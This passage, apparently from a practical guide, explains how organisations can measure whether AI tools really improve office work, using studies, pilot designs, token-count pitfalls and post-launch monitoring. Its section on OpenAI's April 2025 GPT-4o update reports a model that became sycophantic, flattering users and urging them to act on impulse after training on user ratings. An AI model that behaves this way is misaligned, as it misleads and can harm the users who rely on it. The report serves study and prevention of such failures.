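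These are opinions, and METR gives several reasons to doubt them. The respondents were a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. It could see public results for only two, and concluded that both had overstated the value.

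The difference between speed and value would make sense even if everyone had answered accurately, because AI makes some tasks much faster than others and people then change which tasks they do. In a separate note, METR illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day on documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Each takes an hour, and the engineer completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each, so completes four documents and eight pull requests.

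*Uplift* is the factor by which AI raises productivity, and the engineer's uplift depends on which day's work is the basis for the comparison.

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: the work the engineer did before AI | 8 hours without AI / 6 hours with it | 33% |
| Value: what the whole day's work is worth | √(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4) | 41% |
| New tasks: the work the engineer does now | 12 hours without AI / 8 hours with it | 50% |

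The middle row assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. Under this formula, each extra pull request adds value, but less than the one before if the number of documents stays the same. The differences between the rows grow when AI speeds up one task more. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

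Counting output would exaggerate the improvement even more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. In the first example, METR's engineer would have met that goal even though the value of the work rose by only 41%. Engineers can also raise the count by splitting one change into several. METR avoided this in its trials by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

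People given a faster tool do more low-value work, because some jobs that used to take too long to be worth doing become worthwhile. Suppose a clerk could send claimants a friendly letter confirming that their payment hasn't changed. Writing one by hand takes six minutes, so the office never sent any. With AI it takes one minute, and the clerk sends 60 in an hour. Writing them by hand would have taken six hours, so the clerk appears to have saved five. But the office had decided a letter wasn't worth six minutes of a clerk's time. If each is worth two minutes, the 60 letters are worth two hours and took one, so the real gain is one hour.

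METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give a personal example in *Formal Uplift*. One of them began building apps for private use once an AI model could produce a working one at the first attempt. The apparent time saving is large because each app would once have taken months, but that person had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much. For tasks like these, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any amount.

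Cunningham and Whitfill prove that uplift in value lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new ones if several assumptions hold. AI must not slow any task down. People must divide their time to produce the most value, which requires knowing how much AI speeds up each task. More of any kind of work must add value, a mix of tasks must be better than an extreme, and doubling all the work must double its value.

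The assumption about people's knowledge is the weakest, because METR's developers judged their own speed so badly. METR acknowledges that people act on the speedup they perceive, and that they may also use AI to learn or because their employer rewards the wrong things. Any of these could reverse the ranking. If clerks spend more time on a task because they wrongly think AI has made it faster, the value of their work may fall.

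The ranking still helps a manager interpret a claim about time saved. A figure based on the work that people now do with AI is probably too high. The office can get a more cautious figure by measuring how long AI takes on the kinds of letters the office was already answering before it adopted AI.

### Field studies that measured quality

Several studies of office work have measured quality as well as speed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

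A newer study suggests why an office should use more than one measure of quality. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. The company recorded the work of 5,940 customer-service agents for four weeks, then gave a randomly chosen 2,895 of them an AI assistant for another four. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and the agent could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

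Agents with access identified problems 8.2% faster, but whole chats became only 1.1% shorter, a saving of about 6 seconds. Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. But the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, 38% overall, didn't change, so there was no sign that the agents solved more of their problems.

These effects are small partly because agents with access used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and 17.9% never used them. Ni and colleagues compared everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, regardless of use. This is the right comparison for a manager deciding whether to buy licences, because buying a licence doesn't make anyone use it. It also avoids a bias, since the agents who used the assistant most tended to have lower ratings to begin with.

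The best agents did worse with the assistant, though the averages don't show it. Among the fifth of agents with the highest ratings before the experiment, ratings fell and more customers came back. These agents also spent longer away in other chats, so Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted how they worked. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, and the assistant is now old. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small losses in quality among the most skilled, so the benefits office should check the results for its best clerks separately.

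British government departments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, covers 1,000 licences between October and December 2024. Staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

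The department's analysts then corrected the savings using a method other organisations could copy. If someone hadn't used Copilot's output, or had done a task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and image generation went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents hardly changed, falling from 1.5 hours to 1.3. The correction is probably too strict, because some of the new tasks were presumably useful. But the uncorrected figures are too generous, because they count all the time new tasks would have taken by hand as saved.

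Because the diaries still relied on people's estimates, the department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users complete assigned tasks. An analyst who didn't know which participants had used Copilot scored the results out of 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
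| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

So few people took part that any of these differences could be due to who happened to do the task, and Copilot has changed since 2024. The table is more useful as an example of why to use more than one measure. Timings alone would have made Copilot look successful for slides, and the diaries alone would have made it look successful for data analysis.

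The department found no evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, although it collected little data on this. Some staff said they used the time for more strategic work, while others attended training or took a walk at lunchtime. A benefits office that hopes to answer more letters should therefore measure its backlog as well as the time spent on each letter.

DWP, the UK's benefits department, ran a larger trial of Copilot, with 3,549 staff. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimates that users saved 19 minutes a day. Unlike the other department, DWP compared a large group of users with a group of non-users, and it adjusted for differences such as job role and enthusiasm for AI. But staff volunteered for the licences or were nominated by colleagues, all the outcomes were self-reported, and nobody took measurements before the trial. DWP acknowledges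 all three limits. The estimate may be right, but surveys like these can't show whether staff saved that time or only believed they did.

### A pilot that an office can run

The benefits office can avoid most of these problems with a few weeks of planning. Suppose it wants to know whether clerks should use AI drafts to answer letters. It writes the plan below before the pilot starts and has someone outside the project keep a dated copy. The figures are invented.

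| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Cases | 4,000 letters that fit the task specification, answered by 20 clerks over four weeks |
| Baseline | The same clerks and measures for the four weeks before |
| Assignment | Software gives a random half of the letters an AI draft as they arrive |
| Time | From opening the letter to sending the reply, including checking and repairs |
| Quality | Markers who don't know which replies began as AI drafts look for factual errors |
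| Required saving | At least 1 minute per reply, even at the low end of the 95% interval |
| Limit on errors | No more than 1.5 percentage points above replies without AI, even at the high end of the interval |

The baseline shows whether the pilot itself changes how people work. If replies without AI take 10 minutes during the pilot instead of the usual 12, the clerks may be hurrying because they know someone is timing them. The baseline also identifies the strongest clerks, so the office can check whether AI makes their replies worse. The office should compare these clerks' replies with and without AI during the pilot, not their results before and after, because some clerks do best in the baseline month partly by luck and would score lower the next month anyway.

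Assigning letters at random usually gives a more precise result than assigning clerks, because each clerk works both with and without the tool. Suppose the office instead gave the tool to 10 clerks and compared them with the other 10. If clerks' average times typically differ from the mean by 3 minutes, the result would be uncertain by nearly 3 minutes in either direction, which is too much to detect a saving of 2 minutes. Subtracting each clerk's baseline time would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.9 minutes if the clerks' changes from baseline vary by only 1 minute.

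Sometimes the office has to assign clerks, rather than individual letters, to work with or without AI. A clerk who reads good AI drafts all morning may write better replies unaided in the afternoon, which would hide part of AI's benefit if the office compared letters handled by the same clerk. Timing each letter also stops making sense if clerks work on one while an agent handles another. In that case, the office should compare how many acceptable replies each clerk completes in a week.

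However the office assigns the work, it should not have one group work in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) made this compromise in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. Everyone had Copilot, but the afternoon group worked in pairs under a fixed procedure for using it together. That group's documents were worse on average, and the researchers can't rule out that the time of day was partly responsible.

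The afternoon group also handed in far fewer documents, partly because many pairs couldn't connect with each other. Of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers classified, only 37 used Copilot together as planned. Comparing only finished work can mislead when one group finishes less, so the benefits office should account for every letter it assigned, including those that a clerk returned, passed to a colleague or never answered.

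Markers must not be able to tell which replies used AI. The office should put all the replies into the same template, shuffle them and remove any notes about how the clerk wrote them. The Department for Business and Trade observed some Copilot users adding its standard AI disclaimer to their work. A disclaimer like this would show markers which replies used AI. The office can test the blinding by asking markers to guess which replies used AI. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, their opinions of AI could be affecting their marks.

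An AI grader could mark more replies, but its scores might depend on features that have little to do with quality. Farach and colleagues found that their grader was sensitive to document length. They also had eight trained people mark a sample of 96 documents without knowing which group had written them. Since AI drafts are often longer than a clerk's own, the office should compare its grader with human markers separately for each group.

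A reply can satisfy a marker and still cause trouble later, so the office needs at least one measure of what happens next. The simplest is the share of claimants who write or call again within a month about the same matter. Another is whether a colleague can easily take over the case. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with 151 professional developers that tested this for software. Developers extended code that others had written, without using AI themselves. Their time and quality did not differ significantly depending on whether the original code had been written with AI.

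Measuring a change in quality takes a larger sample than measuring a change in speed. Suppose replies take 12.1 minutes on average without AI and 9.6 with it. If individual times typically vary by 8 minutes, the saving is 2.5 minutes, give or take 0.5, which easily passes the test. Suppose also that markers find errors in 72 of the 2,000 replies with AI (3.6%) and 60 of the 2,000 without (3%). Counting an hour of later work for each error would reduce the saving to about 2.1 minutes.

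That is a difference of 0.6 points, with an interval from 0.5 points fewer errors to 1.7 points more. The pilot therefore fails, because the upper end of the interval is above the limit of 1.5 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that only means the office can't tell from the pilot whether errors rose, and they could have risen by more than half. The office could now run a second pilot with new letters or restrict the drafts to simpler ones, but it shouldn't raise the limit to 2 points just because the upper end came out at 1.7.

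Marking 4,000 replies at 5 minutes each takes 333 hours, as much time as the office would save in a month if AI cut 2 minutes from each of 10,000 replies. Measuring the difference in error rates to within half a percentage point would take about 9,000 marked replies in each group. A small office may have to accept a less certain answer about quality or keep marking a sample after launch.

### When staff won't work without AI

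Some clerks may refuse to answer letters without AI, as METR's developers did. Unlike those developers, clerks don't choose which work comes in, so they can't hold back the letters they would rather answer with AI. But they can leave such letters at the bottom of the pile or secretly use a chatbot on their phones. In METR's first trial, researchers found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings.

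Clerks are more likely to agree if the period without AI is short. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. The office could also draw lots to decide when each clerk gets the tool, with one group starting each fortnight. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly compared agents who got their assistant at different times. Every clerk would eventually get the tool, and none would have to give up something they already use. Staggering the start works only before launch, which is a good reason to run the pilot early.

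If some clerks still refuse, the office should identify them before it assigns any letters, record their reasons and leave them out of the comparison. The result then applies only to the others. Suppose 4 of the 20 refuse and AI saves the other 16 an average of 2 minutes a reply (invented figures). If it would have saved the four 6 minutes each, the average for the whole office is 2.8 minutes. If it would have saved them nothing, the average is 1.6. The office can report this range without guessing whether the clerks who refused are right about how much AI helps them.

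If clerks get the tool but won't use it, the office should keep them in the group with access, as Ni and colleagues did, because they will probably still be there after the launch.

Eventually the office may find nobody willing to work without AI. It can still pay a few clerks to answer a fixed set of old letters with and without AI in a separate session, although people may work differently when they know it is a test. For everyday work, it can compare two ways of using AI, as Farach and colleagues did. For example, AI could draft full replies to a random half of the letters and, for the other half, only list the claimant's questions and the relevant rules. This would show the office which version to keep, but not how much AI saves in total.

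## Why counts of AI use mislead

The benefits office will wait at least two months for the results of its pilot, but its supplier's dashboard shows from the first morning how many clerks have logged in and how many drafts they have requested. These counts are free, and they almost always rise in the first months as more staff get accounts and try the tool. A running total, such as "50,000 drafts so far", can't fall even if staff stop using the tool.

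Even companies with far more analysts than a benefits office rely on counts. On 27 October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). The memo explains that the company would rather measure long-term outcomes, but that these can arrive late and be hard to measure or to separate from other trends. Amazon has therefore sometimes counted tokens, adoption of AI tools or code changes instead. The office has the same difficulty, since it may not discover a wrong payment for months.

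### What a count can show

A low count is more informative than a high one. If only 3 of an office's 20 clerks opened an AI tool last month, the tool can't have saved the office much time, however well it did in tests. If all 20 open it every day, it could be saving time or wasting it.

An organisation can also use counts to spot rising bills. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), a Bain & Company consultant said that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, a company would pay $4 million a month.

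But a token count means little without the price. Staff at Meta used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days early in 2026. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, puts the cost at $900 million at Anthropic's published prices, but thinks a discount could have cut it to something over $100 million. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, uses a flat rate of $5 per million tokens for a single employee. At that rate, the total would be about $300 million.

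Managers can also use a count to decide whom to talk to. The e-commerce company Shopify built a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the heaviest users what they are working on. Thawar told Gergely that the company has since renamed it a "usage dashboard" so that nobody competes to reach the top. Shopify also cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day. These cutoffs have caught runaway AI agents and exposed faults in the company's own systems. Thawar has learned more from seeing whose tokens are unusually expensive than from seeing who spends the most, because the people with expensive tokens were often doing in-depth work.

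Counts of AI use don't measure whether an output was right or whether anybody needed it. Bad outputs can even raise the count. In an invented example, clerks keep asking for new drafts of each letter until they get a usable one, and every attempt has the same chance of success. For 1,000 letters, they need about 1,110 prompts with a system that succeeds 90% of the time and 2,000 with one that succeeds half the time. The usage count is therefore 80% higher for the worse system.

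### Tokenmaxxing

Counts become much less reliable once people have a reason to raise them. This is *Goodhart's law*, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). At first, a clerk who requests many drafts probably does so because they help, so the count is some evidence that the drafts are useful. If the office praises heavy users, clerks have a second reason to request drafts, and the count no longer shows whether they request them because they help or because they want praise.

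In early 2026, employees at several large technology companies were *tokenmaxxing*, or using as many tokens as possible whether or not their work improved. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It listed the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". The leader used 281 billion tokens in a month, which Munis estimates could have cost more than $1.4 million. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that people near the top were producing throwaway work, and one engineer linked some service failures to careless AI-generated code.

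Other people inflated their counts so they wouldn't stand out as low users. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they asked AI questions already answered in the documentation and had it build prototypes that they then threw away. The engineer was fairly new and didn't want to be seen as someone who "uses too little AI". At Salesforce, staff could see a minimum expected spend and look up what their colleagues had spent, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone spent 5% more than the previous month's average each month, the average would rise by about 80% in a year, even if nobody did any more useful work.

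Employees may try to raise a count of their AI use even without a formal reward, if they think their manager looks at it. Amazon had a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and it tracked token use on internal leaderboards. In May, the Financial Times reported that staff were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents, to automate unnecessary tasks. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Amazon Employees Are 'Tokenmaxxing' Due To Pressure To Use AI Tools* (2026), Amazon had told employees that token statistics would not affect their performance evaluations, but several believed that managers were watching anyway. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained of too little AI use.

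These are mostly anonymous accounts from a small number of employees. They show that people inflated their counts, but not what share of the tokens was wasted.

Meta's leaderboard came down in April, two days after the news site The Information reported on it. Meta said the employee who built it had chosen to remove it. Amazon closed its leaderboard, KiroRank, in May, and a senior vice-president told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon's official explanation was that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. If some of the recorded use was fake, the count overstated even adoption, one of the few things it can normally measure.

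In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees that it would set token budgets and limits, with automatic alerts for unusual spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that Uber and AT&T were also capping use.

A cap limits spending, but it also sets a target for the same flawed count, this time a maximum instead of a minimum. A clerk who reaches the limit on the 20th has to write the rest of the month's replies without AI, including those for which it helps most. Uber reportedly used up its annual budget for Anthropic's coding tool by April. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) points out that this doesn't show the spending failed to make engineers more productive. To decide whether to spend less, a company needs to know what each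 correct output costs.

### Amazon's October guidance

In a memo accompanying a new description of the software engineer's role, Amazon's engineering leaders call counts of tokens, tool adoption and code changes "deeply flawed", mainly because they are "disconnected from what matters". They warn that such counts can do harm if managers treat them as targets. Inflating token use raises costs, and counting lines of code rewards people for making programs more complicated.

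They also tell engineers what to do when AI doesn't help. According to the rule quoted in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), work that doesn't benefit from current tools is "a finding, not a failing". The engineer should write down why, share it with colleagues, take it to their manager and look for solutions.

A clerk at a benefits office may find that AI drafts of letters about household changes take longer to correct than the letters take to write. If the clerk requests the drafts and deletes them without telling anyone, the office's dashboard will count each one as a success. If the clerk reports the problem, the office can exclude those letters from the task.

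People may find the rule hard to believe, though. Amazon's leaders also tell engineers to use AI in their daily work as soon as possible, and say those who don't are falling behind. The leaders don't specify whether the counts affect formal reviews or promotions, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). Employees who didn't trust Amazon's earlier assurance about evaluations will probably wait to see what happens to the first colleagues who report that AI doesn't help.

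Amazon has kept the counts despite the criticism. Its leaders write that the counts "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that they expect this to continue for some time. Tilo reports that they base this on two observations. The teams that have embraced AI most, which Amazon calls "frontier teams", are delivering more, and teams and individuals who are not adopting AI or raising their output metrics are falling behind.

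The second reason is partly circular. If a team is "falling behind" because it makes fewer code changes, Amazon is using one flawed count to support another. Agents that write more code use more tokens, so code changes and token use would rise together even if nobody needed the code. A correlation with something valuable wouldn't show that AI caused the improvement either, since strong teams may adopt new tools earlier. A helpful tool can also look harmful if lower-rated staff use it most, as they tended to at Alibaba.

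A correlation can also disappear once people know their managers care about the count. Suppose the benefits office tracks five clerks for a week, puts up a leaderboard, and then tracks them for another week.

| Clerk | Drafts requested before the leaderboard | Drafts requested after | Correct replies in each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 110 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 130 | 48 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 56 |
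| D | 80 | 80 | 58 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | 300 | 480 | 272 |

In the first week, drafts and correct replies have a correlation of 0.92, so a manager could reasonably use one as a rough guide to the other. Then A and B, worried about being at the bottom, request drafts they don't need. Use rises by 60%, the number of correct replies stays the same, and the correlation falls to −0.66. A manager who still relied on the first week's correlation would praise A and B, who have the fewest correct replies.

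Amazon has thousands of engineers, so a few who inflate their counts might not destroy the correlation. The correlation may also have recovered since the leaderboard closed. Amazon could check by comparing the correlation before, during and after the leaderboard, using an outcome that engineers can't inflate by running more agents. It could also read a random sample of heavy users' prompts. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that the waste there was obvious to anyone who opened the logged prompts.

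The memo does include a check of this kind, in which managers look at the tenth of AI users who use it least, to find out why, and the tenth who use it most, to see whether they deliver correspondingly more. This is sensible because someone looks at the work. But it would miss people like the Salesforce staff who aimed for just above the average, since they are in neither group.

Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which Tilo describes as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate than a token total if someone other than the engineer decides which code is useful.

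### The case for heavy use

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, made the best-known argument for spending heavily on tokens. At a conference in February, he said a top engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. "It's like, this is easy money," he said, according to Munis. "Keep doing it. No limit."

If the figures are right, the conclusion is too. Spending as much on tokens as on this engineer's salary doubles the cost of the engineer, leaving aside overheads. If output rises fivefold, each piece of work costs 40% of what it did before, and if it rises tenfold, 20%. The spending pays for itself as long as output more than doubles, so capping this engineer's tokens to save money would be a mistake.

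However, Bosworth was describing his best engineer, and outsiders would find it hard to judge the value of the extra work. Most people may gain much less. If an engineer's tokens cost as much as their salary and they produced only 1.4 times as much value (the lowest median estimate in METR's survey of technical workers), each unit of value would cost 43% more.

The State of AI, citing The Information, says Bosworth told staff in an April memo that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it and that token use alone doesn't measure impact. He had defended the token bill of an engineer who was getting results. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips run many AI models, started from the spending instead. He said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens, a standard an engineer can meet without producing anything.

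A more modest argument for rewarding use is that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, made this argument to Roytburg, though he also thought Amazon's situation didn't sound healthy. Shopify's experience supports offering an incentive briefly. Its leaderboard got developers to try tools that were still fairly weak in 2025, and managers looked at what the top users were doing. The benefits office could similarly ask every clerk to try the tool on ten letters and report what happened. That would give clerks a reason to learn how it works, but no reason to keep using it where it doesn't help.

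### Executives and their staff

The people who read the dashboards may also be the ones who think AI saves the most time. In early 2026, the AI consulting firm Section surveyed 5,000 white-collar workers. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that more than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week. Two-thirds of rank-and-file employees said it saved them two hours at most, and 40% of employees said they would be fine with never using AI again.

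Nobody timed this work, so the executives may be wrong about their own speed, as METR's developers were, and so may the employees. But both groups could also be right, because AI can move work from one person to another, as workslop does. Suppose a director saves an hour by using AI to draft a plan, and six members of staff then spend 15 minutes each correcting it (invented figures). The director would be right to report a saving and the staff right to report none, but the organisation has lost half an hour. Platformer cites a study by the software company Workday, which found that extra time spent reviewing AI output offset much of the time that employees said they had saved.

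Executives may also have better tools, or more work that AI does well, such as summarising long documents. Motives could matter too. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and labour at the Brookings Institution, told Platformer that many workers don't see a clear benefit from AI and some see a threat to their jobs. She wouldn't be surprised if the difference in enthusiasm between executives and workers led to a real difference in productivity.

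The survey can't show which explanation is right. In a separate survey of 4,454 chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, 12% said AI had both increased revenue and reduced costs, while 56% said they were getting nothing out of it. This fits the idea that many individual savings never reach the organisation as a whole, though some benefits may take longer to appear in the accounts. To test the idea directly, an organisation would have to follow documents from the person who writes them to the people who use them, and add up the time everyone spends on them.

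### Putting a quality measure beside each count

An organisation can keep its counts of AI use and report each one next to a measure of the quality of the work.

| Activity measure | How it can rise without better work | Quality measure to put beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Letters answered | Wrong replies bring in more letters | Share of letters answered correctly at the first reply |
| Staff who log in each week | Staff think managers are watching | Full time per letter with and without AI, including checking and later repairs |
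| Tokens used | Staff run agents on needless tasks | Cost per correct output, including checking |
| Prompts sent | Bad answers need more attempts | Share of tasks done acceptably at the first attempt |
| Drafts produced | The system writes drafts that nobody uses | Share of drafts that clerks send, and the error rate in those |
| Letters flagged | The system raises more false alarms | Precision and recall |
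| Reports written | Writing one takes less effort than reading it | Share that recipients could use without corrections |
| Code changes | Engineers split one change into several | Share that need no repair within a month |
| Jobs an agent ran | The agent repeats failed jobs | Share in which it completed the whole job and altered nothing else |

The count in the first row can rise while the measure paired with it falls. In an invented example, the benefits office answers 8,000 letters in one month and gets 94% right at the first reply. After it introduces AI drafts, it answers 9,000 in a month and gets 82% right. The count rises by 12.5%, but correct replies fall from 7,520 to 7,380 and wrong ones rise from 480 to 1,620. If half the people who receive a wrong reply write again the same month, the office gets 810 repeat letters instead of 240. Answering those 570 additional letters accounts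 for more than half of the 1,000 extra replies.

Goodhart's law applies to quality measures too. A clerk whose bonus depends on the share of correct replies can spend an hour on each letter, and one whose bonus depends on the number of replies can rush. Reporting both figures discourages these tactics, because improving one figure this way worsens the other. But a clerk who picks the easiest letters improves both figures, so the office should hand out letters in the order they arrive. Clerks also shouldn't mark their own replies. A colleague can mark a random sample that the clerk can't predict.

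## Keeping quality visible after launch

A pilot measures an AI system while everyone is paying attention to it. The benefits office has to keep measuring after launch to find out whether the work stays better, and it has no standard method to copy. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers for NIST and held three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts. Participants complained of a lack of standards, and one said it was often unclear what to monitor and how.

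The NIST report sorts monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and wider effects on society. An office with little time should probably start with the first kind, which it can do with a weekly routine.

### A weekly loop

Suppose the benefits office now uses AI drafts for all 10,000 replies a month, or about 2,300 a week. As before, all figures for the office are invented. Each week, it could do the following:

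1. Software picks 100 replies at random after clerks have sent them, and stores each one with the claimant's letter and the original AI draft.
2. Clerks mark the replies using the rubric. Nobody marks their own, and a second clerk marks ten of them again to check that the markers still agree.
3. The team sorts the errors by cause.
4. It repairs one cause.
5. It reruns the test set on the repaired system.
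6. It tells the people who use the system what it found and what it changed.

For the flagging task, the sample has to include unflagged letters, or the office will never see a missed change.

After five weeks, the office has marked 500 replies and recorded 20 errors, or 4%.

| Cause | Errors | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The system used last year's payment rates | 8 | Replace the document it reads |
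| A line was missing from the scanned text | 4 | Send poor scans to a clerk |
| The letter was outside the specification | 3 | Catch such letters before drafting |
| A clerk changed a correct draft | 3 | Ask the clerk why |
| The marker misread a rule | 2 | Correct the mark and clarify the rubric |

The office kept the original drafts, without which it couldn't tell which errors clerks had introduced. It would normally fix the most common cause of errors first, unless a rarer one does more harm.

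The office should make one repair at a time so it can tell what each one changed. It should rerun the whole test set, not just the letters that failed, because a repair can cause new errors. For example, an instruction to state the current payment rate might put that rate into replies where it doesn't belong. The office can add the failed letters to the development part of the test set.

Some errors appear only later, so after six months the office should also look up what happened to the claims in a few old samples.

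### What complaints and ratings leave out

Counting complaints only catches errors that people notice. A claimant will spot an unanswered question, but may believe a false statement about entitlement if it is worded confidently. A manager may still prefer to count complaints because they take no extra work to collect, whereas marking 100 replies a week at 5 minutes each takes more than eight hours.

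Suppose 400 replies a month are wrong. The error is obvious in 100 of them, and half of the claimants who receive them complain. The error is plausible in the other 300, and only one claimant in 30 complains, so the office receives 60 complaints in total. It then switches to a model that makes half as many obvious errors and twice as many plausible ones. Complaints fall to 45, while wrong replies rise to 650.

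Another problem with ratings is that people reward answers they like. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Of the patients given inappropriate medicines, 7.9% went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medicines. A clinic that judged its prescribing by whether patients went elsewhere would have concluded that the inappropriate prescribing was better. This comparison was devised only after the study, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

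The people who give ratings aren't a random sample either. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that users would probably ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer. In other settings, satisfied users may be more likely to respond. The office can't correct for the bias without knowing its direction, and it would need a random sample to learn that.

Even an honest thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong. Van der Maden and colleagues found that 17 of the 19 practitioners they studied collected user feedback, but six questioned the value of simple ratings. One worked on legal research, where an answer can fail in several specific ways that a thumbs-down doesn't distinguish. Another practitioner's team added a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction.

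Complaints are still useful for finding rare, serious errors. If five replies a month give the wrong appeal deadline, the office's samples will include one in only about one month in five. The office should investigate every complaint but shouldn't treat the number of complaints as an error rate.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

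OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and makes the model more likely to write the kind that score well. For this update, the company made several changes, including adding a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

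The update then did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, which the company judged by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

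Ratings affected both the training and the decision to launch, so the trial partly tested whether users liked a model that OpenAI had trained to be liked. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Reviewing a random sample of conversations would not have helped much either if the reviewers had checked only facts, because an accurate reply can still encourage someone to do something rash.

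This is OpenAI's own early account, and the company says only that ratings "likely" amplified the problem. Most organisations don't train models, but they can make a similar mistake by choosing whichever of two versions staff rate higher. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over poor behaviour even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

### From a bad result to a repair

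The expert testers' impressions came from what practitioners call a *vibe check*, an informal trial by someone who knows what the product should be like. It is one of ten evaluation practices that van der Maden and colleagues identified in interviews between February and May 2025.

| Practice | Practitioners (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Trying the system informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
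| Working with experts in the field | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Turning vague qualities into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing measures that are practical and easy to explain | 14 |
| Turning one-off methods into reusable tools | 11 |
| Getting colleagues to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| Persuading the organisation to evaluate at all | 10 |

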